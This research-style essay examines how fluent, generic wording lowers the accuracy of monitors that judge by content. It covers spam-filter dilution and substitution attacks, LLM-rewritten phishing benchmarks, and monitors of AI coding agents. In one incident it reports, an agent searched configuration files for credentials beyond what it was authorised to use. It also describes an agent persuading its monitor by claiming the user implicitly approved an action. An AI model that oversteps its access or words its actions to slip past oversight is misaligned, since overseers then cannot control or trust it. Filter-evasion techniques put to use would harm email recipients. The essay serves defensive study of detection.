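# Fluent generic language as camouflage against automated monitors

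## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Automated monitors decide which emails reach an inbox, which social media accounts stay open and, increasingly, which commands an AI agent may run. A monitor is any automated system that reads a message, a transcript or a log of actions and decides whether to flag it. Many monitors rely on wording, so they have little basis for flagging well-written, unremarkable text, which resembles most of what honest people send. Camouflage is harmful activity accompanied by such text, whether or not anyone intended the text to hide it. The claim is that ordinary wording makes monitors that judge by wording less reliable, while evidence about conduct remains reliable.

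Phishing, the impersonation of a trusted party to obtain money or passwords, is a simple example. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of phishing written by language models, gives this crude message: "Your Paypall account has been suspended; please verify it within 30 minutes." It divides such a message into a pretext (the suspension and the false name), a requested action (verify), pressure (the half hour) and a means of acting, usually a link. Now suppose the same sender writes as an accounts department would, saying that the account is due for its periodic review and asking the reader to confirm the details on the linked page. The new message has no misspelt name or deadline. It still has a pretext, a request and a link, but honest companies send messages with those parts every day.

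The polite version still leaves some evidence in the link's destination and the sender's address, from which the recipient may never have received a message before. It also still asks for account details, though this is weak evidence because real companies ask for them too.

Attackers were writing generic messages that are hard to filter long before language models could help them. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) studied attacks in which an outsider poses as a colleague of the target. In a random sample of 3,000 attacks, about 60% contained no link, and 12% only tried to start a conversation. The entire body of one email was "Joe, are you available for something urgent?" A filter that flagged that sentence would probably also flag a good share of ordinary office mail. The header was more revealing because it directed replies to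 an outside mailbox instead of the displayed address.

### Fluency and genericness

Fluent text is free of errors and awkward phrasing. Generic text contains little that is distinctive or specific, so it resembles a lot of other legitimate text. Machine writing tends to have both properties, which is probably why people confuse them. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarises earlier studies reporting that large language models (LLMs) write grammatical, coherent prose with a narrower vocabulary and fewer content words than people use. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) cites further work on the reduced specificity and stock phrasing of LLM text.

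Either property can occur alone, though. A hurried "pls see attchd, thx" is very generic but full of errors. A letter that discusses the recipient's current project in detail can be fluent without being generic.

Fluency and genericness also defeat different detectors. According to *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), phishing before LLMs was often easy to identify by its poor grammar, spelling errors and odd word combinations. Fluent text removes these signs, even when it is highly specific. Genericness removes the unusual phrases that link a message to a known scam, or the personal habits that would distinguish the real sender from an impostor. Cidon and colleagues considered using such habits as evidence of impersonation but concluded that they could not rely on them too heavily, because attackers take care to make their messages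 look legitimate. Genericness can also make a message easier to detect, since some authorship detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, look for the same predictable wording that helps a message blend in.

One way to measure genericness is to represent each text as a list of numbers, such as word weights, and compute the cosine of the angle between two lists. With word weights, the result is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) used a cosine measure to find that LLM-written phishing was closer to legitimate email than older phishing was, and inferred that the newer messages are more likely to evade detection. That seems plausible, but the cosine measures only how closely the text resembles legitimate email, and a detector might still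 catch it.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) found that human-written research abstracts were slightly more similar to one another than abstracts an LLM had generated or rewritten. The average similarity was 0.101 for human-written abstracts, 0.098 for LLM-generated ones and 0.081 for LLM-rewritten ones. The paper suggests that strong conventions in the field make human abstracts formulaic. However, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that controlled studies partly support the idea that LLMs make writing more uniform. Knowing that a machine wrote a text is therefore a poor guide to whether it is generic, so a test of camouflage has to examine the wording itself.

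### Camouflage and other kinds of concealment

Several related tricks require different defences. Steganography hides a second message inside innocent-looking text, and a recipient who knows the scheme can recover it. Encoding prevents the monitor from reading the content, but encoded text often looks odd enough to draw attention. Prompt injection redirects a language model by planting instructions in material it will read. For example, an injection might instruct a monitor to approve whatever follows. This doesn't work on a simple word filter, which can't follow instructions. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists rephrasing and instruction injection as separate manipulations of an LLM that reads email, which seems right.

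In camouflage, the words mean what they appear to mean, and the monitor reads every one correctly. It reaches the wrong verdict because the wording contains too little information about the harm.

Camouflage can also be unplanned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, which Anthropic tuned largely to catch "overeager" behaviour. In one incident, the agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Behaviour like this is ordinary problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised, so there is no hostile reasoning for a monitor to find. If the agent gives a sincere, reasonable-sounding account of such a step, that account is camouflage by the definition above, even though the agent hid nothing. An agent that argues for its action, for instance by writing that the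 user had implicitly approved it, is harder to classify. The argument does push the monitor towards approval, but it is ordinary prose and contains no command, so it also counts as camouflage.

### Content and behaviour in three settings

A content signal is evidence from the words in a message. A behavioural signal is evidence from what a sender, account or AI agent does, including its history, connections and timing.

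For a mail filter, the content is the subject line and the body. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran (2022) lists behavioural signals: characteristics of the sending IP address, the domains involved, whether bulk senders authenticate themselves, and what users do with the message, such as marking it as spam. Cidon and colleagues divided their detector in much the same way. One classifier checks the header for signs of impersonation, using a record of the addresses each employee normally uses, and only messages with suspicious headers go on to the text classifiers.

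In account moderation, content means the posts and the profile text, while behaviour covers the account's age, whom it follows and how it coordinates with other accounts. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the company's policy on networks of fake accounts, applies "agnostic of content or ideology". Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) had already said that the company acts on behaviour, not on who the actors are or "what they say". Neither policy statement measures how well the approach works.

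The newest setting is the monitoring of AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing tool calls, which are commands to run a program, edit a file or send a web request. Its monitor is often an LLM judge, a large language model asked to grade or classify a text. In this setting, the content is what the agent writes, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts), and the behaviour is its tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the tools' outputs, so the monitor receives only the user's messages and the tool calls and judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic put the removed material back, the monitor did worse on the company's test of overeager actions.

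Such monitors are now widely used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced one as the default for new sessions on most subscription plans from August 2026. In the company's own experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%.

Text and behaviour are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because a tool call is itself text and can come with a reassuring description. Anthropic therefore removes the descriptions and directs the monitor to judge a command by its real effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it sees, which may be actions, outputs, internal activations or the chain of thought. In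 almost every setting OpenAI studied, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than watching actions and outputs alone, so behaviour is not always the better evidence. How far an operator should rely on the chain of thought is a separate question if the model is untrusted, meaning that the operator cannot assume its good intentions.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Monitors commonly compute a score for each item and flag everything above a threshold that the operator sets. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

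In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained classifiers to tell automated accounts ("bots") from people. The data were 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, of which Katyal held back 730 for testing (314 bots and 416 humans). One classifier used features of the tweet and profile text, and another used account history, such as age and follower counts.

| | Text features | Account history |
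|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged (true positives, TP) | 213 | 277 |
| Bots missed (false negatives, FN) | 101 | 37 |
| Humans flagged (false positives, FP) | 54 | 14 |
| Humans passed (true negatives, TN) | 362 | 402 |
| True positive rate | 68% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 3% |
| MCC | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.842 | 0.981 |

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is a correlation between verdicts and true labels. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 no better than chance, and it follows from the four counts:

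$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

AUC is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. MCC describes the monitor at only one threshold. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) argues for MCC. AUC is still useful for studying camouflage because it shows whether the scores of harmful and harmless items have moved closer together, regardless of where the operator set the threshold.

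In practice, an operator has to choose a threshold, and the rarity of attacks limits that choice. In the email that Cidon and colleagues studied, fewer than one message in 50,000 was an attack of the kind they sought. At that rate, a monitor with a 3% false positive rate would flag about 30,000 honest messages in every million, which would contain fewer than 20 attacks. They aimed for one false positive per million messages. With a threshold that strict, camouflage only has to remove enough evidence to bring a harmful message's score below the threshold, even if the message still looks suspicious.

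Anthropic reports a similar trade-off. A fast first check, which errs toward blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower check of the actions it flagged cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so a single miss changes the miss rate by about two percentage points.

Perplexity describes a text and not a monitor. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and for a text of N words the perplexity is

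$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Familiar, predictable text scores low. Perplexity doesn't measure harm, so a tax office's form letter and a good forgery of it would score about the same.

### The claim in testable form

If the claim is true, rewording a set of harmful items so that they read as ordinary, while changing nothing else, will move their content scores closer to those of harmless items and lower a content monitor's AUC toward 0.5. Scores based on behaviour will stay the same. The first prediction is wrong if the content monitor ranks the reworded items as well as it ranked the originals, and the second is wrong if the behavioural scores get worse.

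Katyal ran something close to this test. Altering the bots' tweets to match human ones in links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. Replacing the classifier's feature values with values drawn from human accounts lowered it to 0.466, slightly below chance. The account-history classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 throughout.

This is weaker support than it looks. The text classifier relied on simple counts of things like words, links and exclamation marks, and never examined vocabulary. The tweets date from 2017 and 2018, and no language model did the rewriting. The experiment removed the surface look of spam, which has little to do with grammar or genericness. The 0.981 could not have changed, because none of the account-history features depends on the text of a tweet.

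The second prediction is therefore nearly true by definition for evidence like account age, and the open empirical question is how easily a sender can change the behaviour as well as the wording. Katyal concedes that an attacker can buy old accounts with a believable history. Wording can also affect some behavioural evidence through human readers. Gmail's filters learn from spam reports, and a reader fooled by smooth wording does not report the message.

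The hard part of any such test is changing only the wording. Chen and colleagues found that most of the detectors they tried did worse on collections of LLM-written phishing than on human-written ones, but they warn that other differences between the collections may partly explain the gap. They then compared three ways of rewording the same 1,600 phishing messages. The detectors' verdicts differed significantly between rewordings, and because the source messages were identical, the rewording must account for the difference.

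## How word-based spam filters score a message, and what ordinary words do to the score

A naive Bayes filter scores an email by adding up evidence from individual words, which makes it the easiest monitor in which to see why rewording changes a verdict. The programmer Paul Graham popularized the method in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), and his *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) dated the first papers on it to 1998. Counting words works because spam uses different language from other mail. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) described spam as a distinctive genre, often about topics that rarely come up in legitimate mail.

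### Adding up the words

To build the filter, someone sorts past mail into spam and legitimate messages. The filter then gives each word a weight, the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that appears in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail is ten times as common in spam, so its weight is log 10, or about 2.3. If the frequencies were reversed, the weight would be about -2.3.

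The filter then scores a new message by adding the weights of its words to the prior log-odds, which express how common spam is before anyone looks at the wording. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), write the sum as

$$S=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

where the $x_i$ are the features of the message, here its words. The probability that the message is spam is $1/(1+e^{-S})$, and the filter flags the message if this exceeds a threshold.

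Adding up the word scores is correct only if each word occurs independently of the others, both within spam and within legitimate mail. This "naive" assumption is false, since a message containing "credit" is more likely than most to contain "card". The filter often works well anyway, but it doesn't check whether the words in a message belong together.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the prior log-odds are 0. A message contains two words that are ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, each of which adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and a third that is one and a half times as common, which adds 0.4. The total is 5, which gives a spam probability of 0.993. The other words in the message are equally common in spam and legitimate mail. Each adds log 1, which is 0, so they don't change the score however many there are.

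Suppose the message also contains ten words typical of legitimate mail, each with a weight of -0.6, which means it is about 1.8 times as common there as in spam. The sum falls from 5 to -1, and the probability of spam falls to 0.27. This effect is called dilution: the words typical of spam are still in the message, but the ordinary words outweigh them.

Substitution instead removes the words that suggest spam. If neutral words replace all three, the sum is 0 and the probability is 0.5, which is the prior. The message then contains no evidence either way, whereas the diluted message contained evidence of innocence. Graham's threshold was 0.9, which corresponds to a sum of about 2.2, so both the diluted and the substituted message would pass. The diluted message would have passed with only five of its ten ordinary words. Lowering the threshold to just below 0.5 would catch the substituted message,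 but also every legitimate message made up of neutral words.

### What the early studies of dilution measured

Graham built his filter from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, counting the headers and formatting code as well as the text. To avoid flagging legitimate mail, he doubled the counts from the legitimate messages. The filter scored each new message on the fifteen words or code fragments that were furthest from neutral in either direction. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. But these results come from one person's inbox, and Brunton (2013) points out in *Spam*, a history of the subject, that Graham had an unusually distinctive vocabulary and maintained the filter with great care.

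One spam that got through Graham's filter was diluted by accident. It advertised something to do with web programming and was full of words from his ordinary mail, such as "perl" and "python". In log-odds, the three items among its top fifteen that indicate spam add about 10 to the score, and the other twelve subtract about 45. Graham expected most other people's filters to catch the message, because the five most innocent words would be neutral for them. That seems optimistic, because the remaining ten items still sum to about -12, partly because two of them are Graham's first name and surname, and most people's mail contains their own name. Another person's mail would, however, give all these words different weights.

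*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes another, more general defence from Graham. To outweigh incriminating words, a sender needs especially innocent ones, which are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work. These words differ for each recipient, and the sender has no way of knowing them.

This defence depends on each person having their own filter. Lowd and Meek tested filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages pooled from many users, where a word only has to be typical of legitimate mail on average. They estimated that a sender with no feedback from the filter could get half of the currently blocked spam past naive Bayes by adding 112 words to each message. The figure was 149 for a maximum entropy filter, which also sums word weights but fits them all together. Lowd and Meek extrapolated both figures from typical word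 weights. They also assumed a threshold that flags 10% of legitimate mail, far more than most operators would accept, but the filters were more vulnerable when they tried 5%.

In the same study, adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them that they had become a sign of spam. Graham-Cumming had found much the same in an earlier test, in which only 0.04% of spams padded with random words got through. According to Brunton, random words also fail because most words in a dictionary are so rare that a filter has little evidence about them either way, so they leave the score unchanged.

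The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, partly because it put large weights on some individual words. Those weights also made it easier to fool when an attacker could send test messages. The attacker could then get half of the blocked spam through by adding nine words, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on unaltered mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch camouflaged spam.

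In *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, Webb, Chitti and Pu (2005) used about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones. They camouflaged spam by combining it with portions of legitimate messages. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) reports that the study's four filters were up to 98% accurate on normal mail, but only 50% to 75% accurate on the camouflaged messages.

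This padding didn't have to make sense to a reader. Brunton analyzes one message assembled from a fairy tale, a Conan Doyle novel, a Malay epic and a Sinclair Lewis novel. A person would find it bizarre, and it would look normal only by the filter's word counts.

### Substitution and rewriting by language models

Graham predicted in 2002 that spammers would eventually have to resort to messages like "Thought you should check out the following", followed by a link. This is the extreme case of substitution, in which the sales pitch is gone and almost every remaining word is neutral. Someone would have had to write such messages by hand then, but a language model can now rewrite existing messages in bulk.

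In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a trained naive Bayes filter on 600 phishing emails. The filter missed 33 of the original emails, 82 after GPT-4o rewrote their subject lines and bodies, and 182 after a second kind of rewriting, for which the model also received examples. The rewriting worked mainly by replacing words such as "urgent", which had raised the original scores, with the neutral language of account notices. This moved the scores towards the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. Some of the new words are more common in legitimate mail than in phishing, so there was probably a little dilution as well.

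Rewriting whole sentences seems to get more spam past filters than replacing well-known spam words. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, took old spam that the open-source filter SpamAssassin had caught and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the bodies. With the headers cut to a minimum, 101 of 137 rewritten messages (73.7%) passed. When they instead replaced words from a published list of spam vocabulary with milder ones, at most 0.4% passed. One likely reason is that filters also use evidence other than the words people associate with spam. In Graham's mail, the formatting code for bright red was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term, but it would not appear on a list of pushy sales words. A full rewrite can remove such evidence even if nobody has identified it.

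The 73.7%, however, comes from a small group of messages. Without full headers, SpamAssassin had caught only 189 of 2,091 spams before any rewriting, and the 137 messages came from that group. When Josten and Weis kept the original headers, only 9.4% of 1,135 rewritten messages passed, presumably because rewriting the body left the evidence in the headers unchanged.

It is also doubtful that the experiment tested naive Bayes, despite the paper's title. According to Apache SpamAssassin's documentation, the program ignores its Bayesian component until it has learned from at least 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. Josten and Weis used the default configuration and describe no such training, so the rewritten messages may have evaded only SpamAssassin's hand-written rules. Even after training, the word score is only one of many that the program adds together. By default, a Bayesian spam probability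 of 95% adds 3 points, and the program marks a message as spam at about 5, according to slides from a 2025 talk at Chemnitzer Linux-Tage, a German Linux conference.

### Replies to dilution, and why substitution is harder

A diluted message still contains the words that suggest it is spam, and a filter can use that evidence if it keeps ordinary words from offsetting it. Jorgensen and colleagues did this by dividing each message into parts and flagging the whole message if any part looked like spam. Their most successful method sorted the words into three groups: typical of spam, neutral and typical of legitimate mail. In the worked example, the group typical of spam would still score 5, because the ten added words would fall into a different group.

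They tested this on 36,674 emails, training each filter on one period and testing it on the next. They padded half of the spam messages with up to 500 ordinary words each, and set each filter's threshold so that nine in ten flagged messages were spam.

| Filter | True positive rate, no added words | True positive rate, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
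| Upper and lower halves scored separately | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Word groups scored separately | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Since only half of the spam contained added words, a rate of 0.500 suggests that naive Bayes missed nearly all of the diluted messages. Scoring the word groups separately prevented most of this loss but made the filter slightly worse at detecting unaltered spam. It could also cause the filter to flag legitimate mail. If the telling words in a genuine bank notice add up to 3 and the ordinary words add up to -4, the full sum is -1 and the notice passes. Scored separately, the telling words give a spam probability of 0.95, and the filter flags the notice.

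A more drastic defense is to ignore ordinary words. Jorgensen and colleagues trained a logistic regression filter only on words typical of spam, and adding ordinary words no longer affected it. But it never caught more than about 72% of the spam, because much of what distinguishes spam from legitimate mail in borderline cases is evidence that a message is legitimate. Graham's rule of using the fifteen most telling items is milder, since it counts evidence both for and against spam. It would not help in the worked example, where only thirteen words have any weight and all of them would count.

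Retraining changes the weights. If enough diluted spam goes into the spam pile, the ten ordinary words become as common there as in legitimate mail. Their weights rise from -0.6 to 0, and the sum in the example returns to 5. Webb and colleagues proposed this remedy, and Lowd and Meek found it very effective. Their strongest attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy, but after retraining both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. However, the attacks used the same word lists before and after retraining. Jorgensen and colleagues stress that retraining works only when the same ordinary words recur.

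Training a filter on spam that contains common words can also make it more likely to flag honest mail, because those words no longer count in the mail's favor. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which the training spam contained common English words. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

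These remedies are much less effective once neutral words have replaced the telling ones. Scoring the parts separately no longer isolates a group of spam words, and a filter that counts only telling words finds none. Retraining can help only if the replacement words are more common in spam than in honest mail. If forged account notices use the same words as real ones at the same rates, each word's ratio is 1 and its weight is 0, no matter how much mail the filter is trained on.

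Real rewriting has not reached that limit. When Afane and colleagues added rewritten phishing to the training data, naive Bayes's accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by about 10%, and a support vector machine, another standard text classifier, reached 94.4%. The rewritten emails must have kept some wording that set them apart. But language models had produced the rewritten emails in both the training and test data, so the filters may partly have learned wording typical of those models. The legitimate emails also came from online discussions and newsletters, which probably contain few account notices. Retraining would probably help less in an inbox with many genuine account notices.

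Graham suggested counting pairs of words if single words stopped being enough. In his mail, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96, but he expected "special offers" to score 0.99 and "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", to score 0.1 or less. Pairs restore some of the context that the independence assumption ignores, and modern detectors, ten of which Chen and colleagues benchmarked, can use much more. Neither would distinguish a forged notice from a genuine one with the same text. Graham expected the classification of such a message to depend on its link, and guessed that spammers would find innocent-looking headers even harder to produce than innocent-looking text.

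## How phishing detectors perform when a language model rewrites the message

Newer phishing detectors do more than add up word weights. Some are neural networks that process whole sentences, some count features of style, and some prompt a language model to assess the email. In principle, they could recognize a request for a password however politely the sender phrased it. But in 2024, Afane and colleagues reported that rephrasing by a language model lowered the accuracy of every detector they tested, including commercial filters and language models. Later studies have used more detectors and better controls, and their results are more mixed.

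### A benchmark of ten detectors

The broadest comparison is the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, first posted in August 2025 and since revised. Five of its ten detectors come from academic papers. Of these, SecureNet, T5-Phishing and ScamLLM are neural text classifiers. XGBoost, named after a machine learning method, uses counts of stylistic features, and PiMRef checks whether the organization an email claims to come from matches the sender's address. The other five are SpamAssassin, Rspamd, SpamScanner, Phishing Email Agent and Phishing V3. Chen and colleagues call these "industrial", but all five are publicly available programs, and none is a large commercial filter like Gmail's.

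The test messages came from public datasets released in the previous three years, and the benchmark left out any that a detector's developers had reported using for training. Both the human-written and the machine-written messages included phishing and harmless mail. Chen and colleagues ran each detector as released, without retraining. They used MCC as a main measure because phishing and harmless messages were unequal in number, and because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall (the true positive rate) but an MCC of 0.

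Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on machine-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276. Only Phishing Email Agent improved, from 0.2174 to 0.2749, but it performed poorly on both kinds of message.

Other differences between the datasets, such as their email headers, may account for part of the drop. In *PiMRef*, the paper that introduced the detector of that name, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also tested an older detector called D-Fence, which relies heavily on the number of mail servers listed in a message's header. D-Fence flagged 97% of the harmless emails in one collection and none of the machine-written phishing in four others, probably for reasons unrelated to the prose.

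The same problem affects two filters in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that Rspamd caught about half of ordinary phishing but under 1% of machine-written phishing. SpamAssassin also caught under 1% of machine-written phishing, but it caught only 2% to 8% of ordinary phishing. The rules these filters triggered most often concern formatting and delivery, such as invisible parts or a date in the past. Phishing that researchers generate with a language model may lack these traces, so a filter can miss it for reasons unrelated to the wording.

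### Persuasion in phishing and in harmless mail

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the messages persuade. They used an existing model to score each message on pairs of six principles of persuasion: authority, liking, reciprocity, social proof, scarcity and commitment. For example, an email from a supposed dean with a deadline would combine authority with scarcity. There are 21 pairs, including each principle paired with itself.

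In human-written mail, phishing scored significantly higher than harmless mail on every reported pair. In machine-written mail, this was true of only two pairs. Harmless mail scored significantly higher on twelve, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

The differences were never large, however. Chen and colleagues measured them with a rank-biserial correlation, which equals twice the AUC minus 1. The human-written pairs have converted AUCs of 0.55 to 0.65, so even the best separated phishing from harmless mail only moderately well. The two surviving pairs in machine-written mail have an AUC of about 0.52, barely above chance. A signal this weak is unlikely to explain SecureNet's whole decline.

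The gap could have closed because phishing became less persuasive or because harmless mail became more so. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues computed a phishing-specific shift for each pair $p$:

$$\kappa_p=\delta_p^{P}-\delta_p^{B}$$

Here $\delta_p^{P}$ is the median score of machine-written phishing minus the median score of human-written phishing, and $\delta_p^{B}$ is the same difference for harmless ("benign") mail. If $\kappa_p$ is positive, machine writing raised the score more for phishing than for harmless mail.

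For liking paired with itself, the median rose by 0.699 in phishing and by 0.807 in harmless mail, so $\kappa_p$ is -0.108. In most pairs, machine-written phishing was more persuasive than human-written phishing, but harmless mail changed even more. A likely reason is that language models make nearly all correspondence warmer and more courteous, whatever its purpose.

Machine-written phishing scores higher on persuasion than human-written phishing, which already scores higher than human-written harmless mail. In an inbox where honest people still write their own messages, machine-written phishing should therefore stand out more than human-written phishing does. The contrast disappears only if the harmless mail is machine-written too, so the signal would weaken as honest senders adopted language models.

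Detectors also respond differently to persuasion. SecureNet was more likely to miss messages that scored high on liking, whereas XGBoost and Rspamd were more likely to catch them.

### Explicit requests matter more than style

A clearer pattern appears in what the messages ask for. Chen and colleagues grouped recurring words and phrases into eight characteristics, including urgency, login or account requests, requests to submit information, and conversational wording. They then took machine-written phishing that SecureNet, the best academic detector in the benchmark, had caught, and compared the messages that Phishing V3, the best industrial detector, also caught with those it missed.

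Urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the messages that Phishing V3 missed than in those it caught, depending on which language model had written them. The difference was 17 to 34 points for login or account requests and 17 to 28 points for requests to submit information. Conversational wording differed by less than 4 points, and the difference was never significant. Instructions to visit a page or address showed no consistent difference.

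This complicates the idea that phishing escapes detection because of its fluent, natural style. Phishing V3 seems to depend on explicit demands, and it misses messages without them, conversational or not. Replacing telling words with neutral ones, which defeats naive Bayes, apparently still works on some modern detectors.

A phishing message with less urgent wording may get past a detector and still make its reader feel hurried. In one set of rewritten phishing messages, those that SecureNet missed used less urgent wording than those it caught, but scored higher on scarcity, the principle behind most time pressure. These are correlations, though, and the missed messages may have differed in other ways too.

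### Controlled comparisons

One of the two benchmark tests that avoid the problem of mismatched datasets compares three ways of rewording the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet's MCC fell from 0.74 on one of the more constrained rewritings to 0.46 on the freest. ScamLLM's fell from 0.57 to 0.01, which is no better than chance, while SpamAssassin's rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Because the test did not compare the rewritten messages with the originals, it shows that the manner of rewriting affects detection but not how much rewriting itself reduces it.

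In the other test, Chen and colleagues kept the instructions and the procedure fixed and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing. The MCC of four of the detectors was:

| Detector | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ScamLLM | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
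| Phishing V3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

SecureNet does well on phishing written by Llama and Ministral but worse than ScamLLM on phishing from the other four models. Phishing V3 performs consistently except on DeepSeek's messages, where it is almost useless. These differences may arise in part because the models phrase requests differently. Direct instructions to visit a page or address appeared in 37% of GPT-5.4's messages and 84% of Gemini's. Testing a detector on phishing from one language model therefore shows little about how well it will detect phishing from another.

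On DeepSeek's phishing, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the messages and XGBoost caught 87.8%, but recall alone is misleading here because the two have almost the same MCC. If the test set had equal numbers of phishing and harmless messages, those figures would imply that XGBoost also flagged about 72% of the harmless mail, while SecureNet flagged almost none. Neither would be of much use as a filter, since SecureNet let nearly everything through and XGBoost flagged most messages of either kind.

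In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) directly compared human-written and machine-written phishing while holding the harmless mail constant, which the benchmark does not do. Their dataset contains each email in four versions, one written by a person and three rewritten by language models. They trained detectors on human-written emails, set each to flag 1% of harmless mail, and tested them on human-written and machine-written versions of other emails.

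Machine rewriting reduced recall for only one of the five detectors, a rule that measured how many words an email shared with known phishing. Its recall fell from 44.0% to 27.2%. A trained classifier based on word weights caught 89.8% of human-written phishing and 91.7% of machine-written phishing. A classifier based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, caught 91.6% and 92.6%.

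These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that fluent rewriting defeats content detectors in general. They may differ from earlier findings because the rewriting had a different purpose. Chen and colleagues tested 1,600 messages using methods meant to make phishing harder to detect, whereas plain rephrasing may leave most of the evidence in place. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the rewriting in their dataset changed the wording but not the content.

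They also put all versions of an email in the same set, either training or test. In earlier work they had split the emails randomly, so 96% of the test emails had another version in the training data. Their earlier detector caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version there, but 82.1% of the few that didn't. Other studies that mix original and rewritten emails could easily overstate their detectors' accuracy in the same way.

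A change in the harmless mail did disrupt the detectors. Hakim and colleagues set thresholds on legitimate email from 2002, again aiming to flag 1% of it, and then applied the detectors to the newer dataset. The trained detectors flagged 20% to 23% of its harmless mail. Their AUC was still about 0.98, so they ranked phishing above harmless mail very well, but their thresholds were too low for the newer mail.

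SecureNet's MCC fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276, but MCC depends on the threshold, and every detector in the benchmark kept its original settings. SecureNet may have lost its ability to tell phishing from harmless mail, as camouflage predicts, or the scores for both kinds of mail may have shifted together. An operator could largely fix such a shift by resetting the threshold on recent mail. Chen and colleagues report no AUC, so their results can't show which happened.

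Modern detectors are also still vulnerable to dilution. Hakim and colleagues' own detector, CyberCane, scores an email by how closely its embedding resembles those of known phishing. With thresholds set on the 2002 mail, it caught 86% of unpadded phishing emails but only 52% when an equal length of legitimate text was added to them. Scoring each email in segments and using the highest score raised detection of the padded emails to 72%. Jorgensen and colleagues had applied essentially the same remedy to word filters.

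### Detectors that do well on machine-written phishing

Several studies report high detection rates, but *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Opara, Modesti and Golightly, 2025) found low rates for two of the three email services it tested with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. According to Teesside University's summary of the study, Gmail let 86% of the emails through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%.

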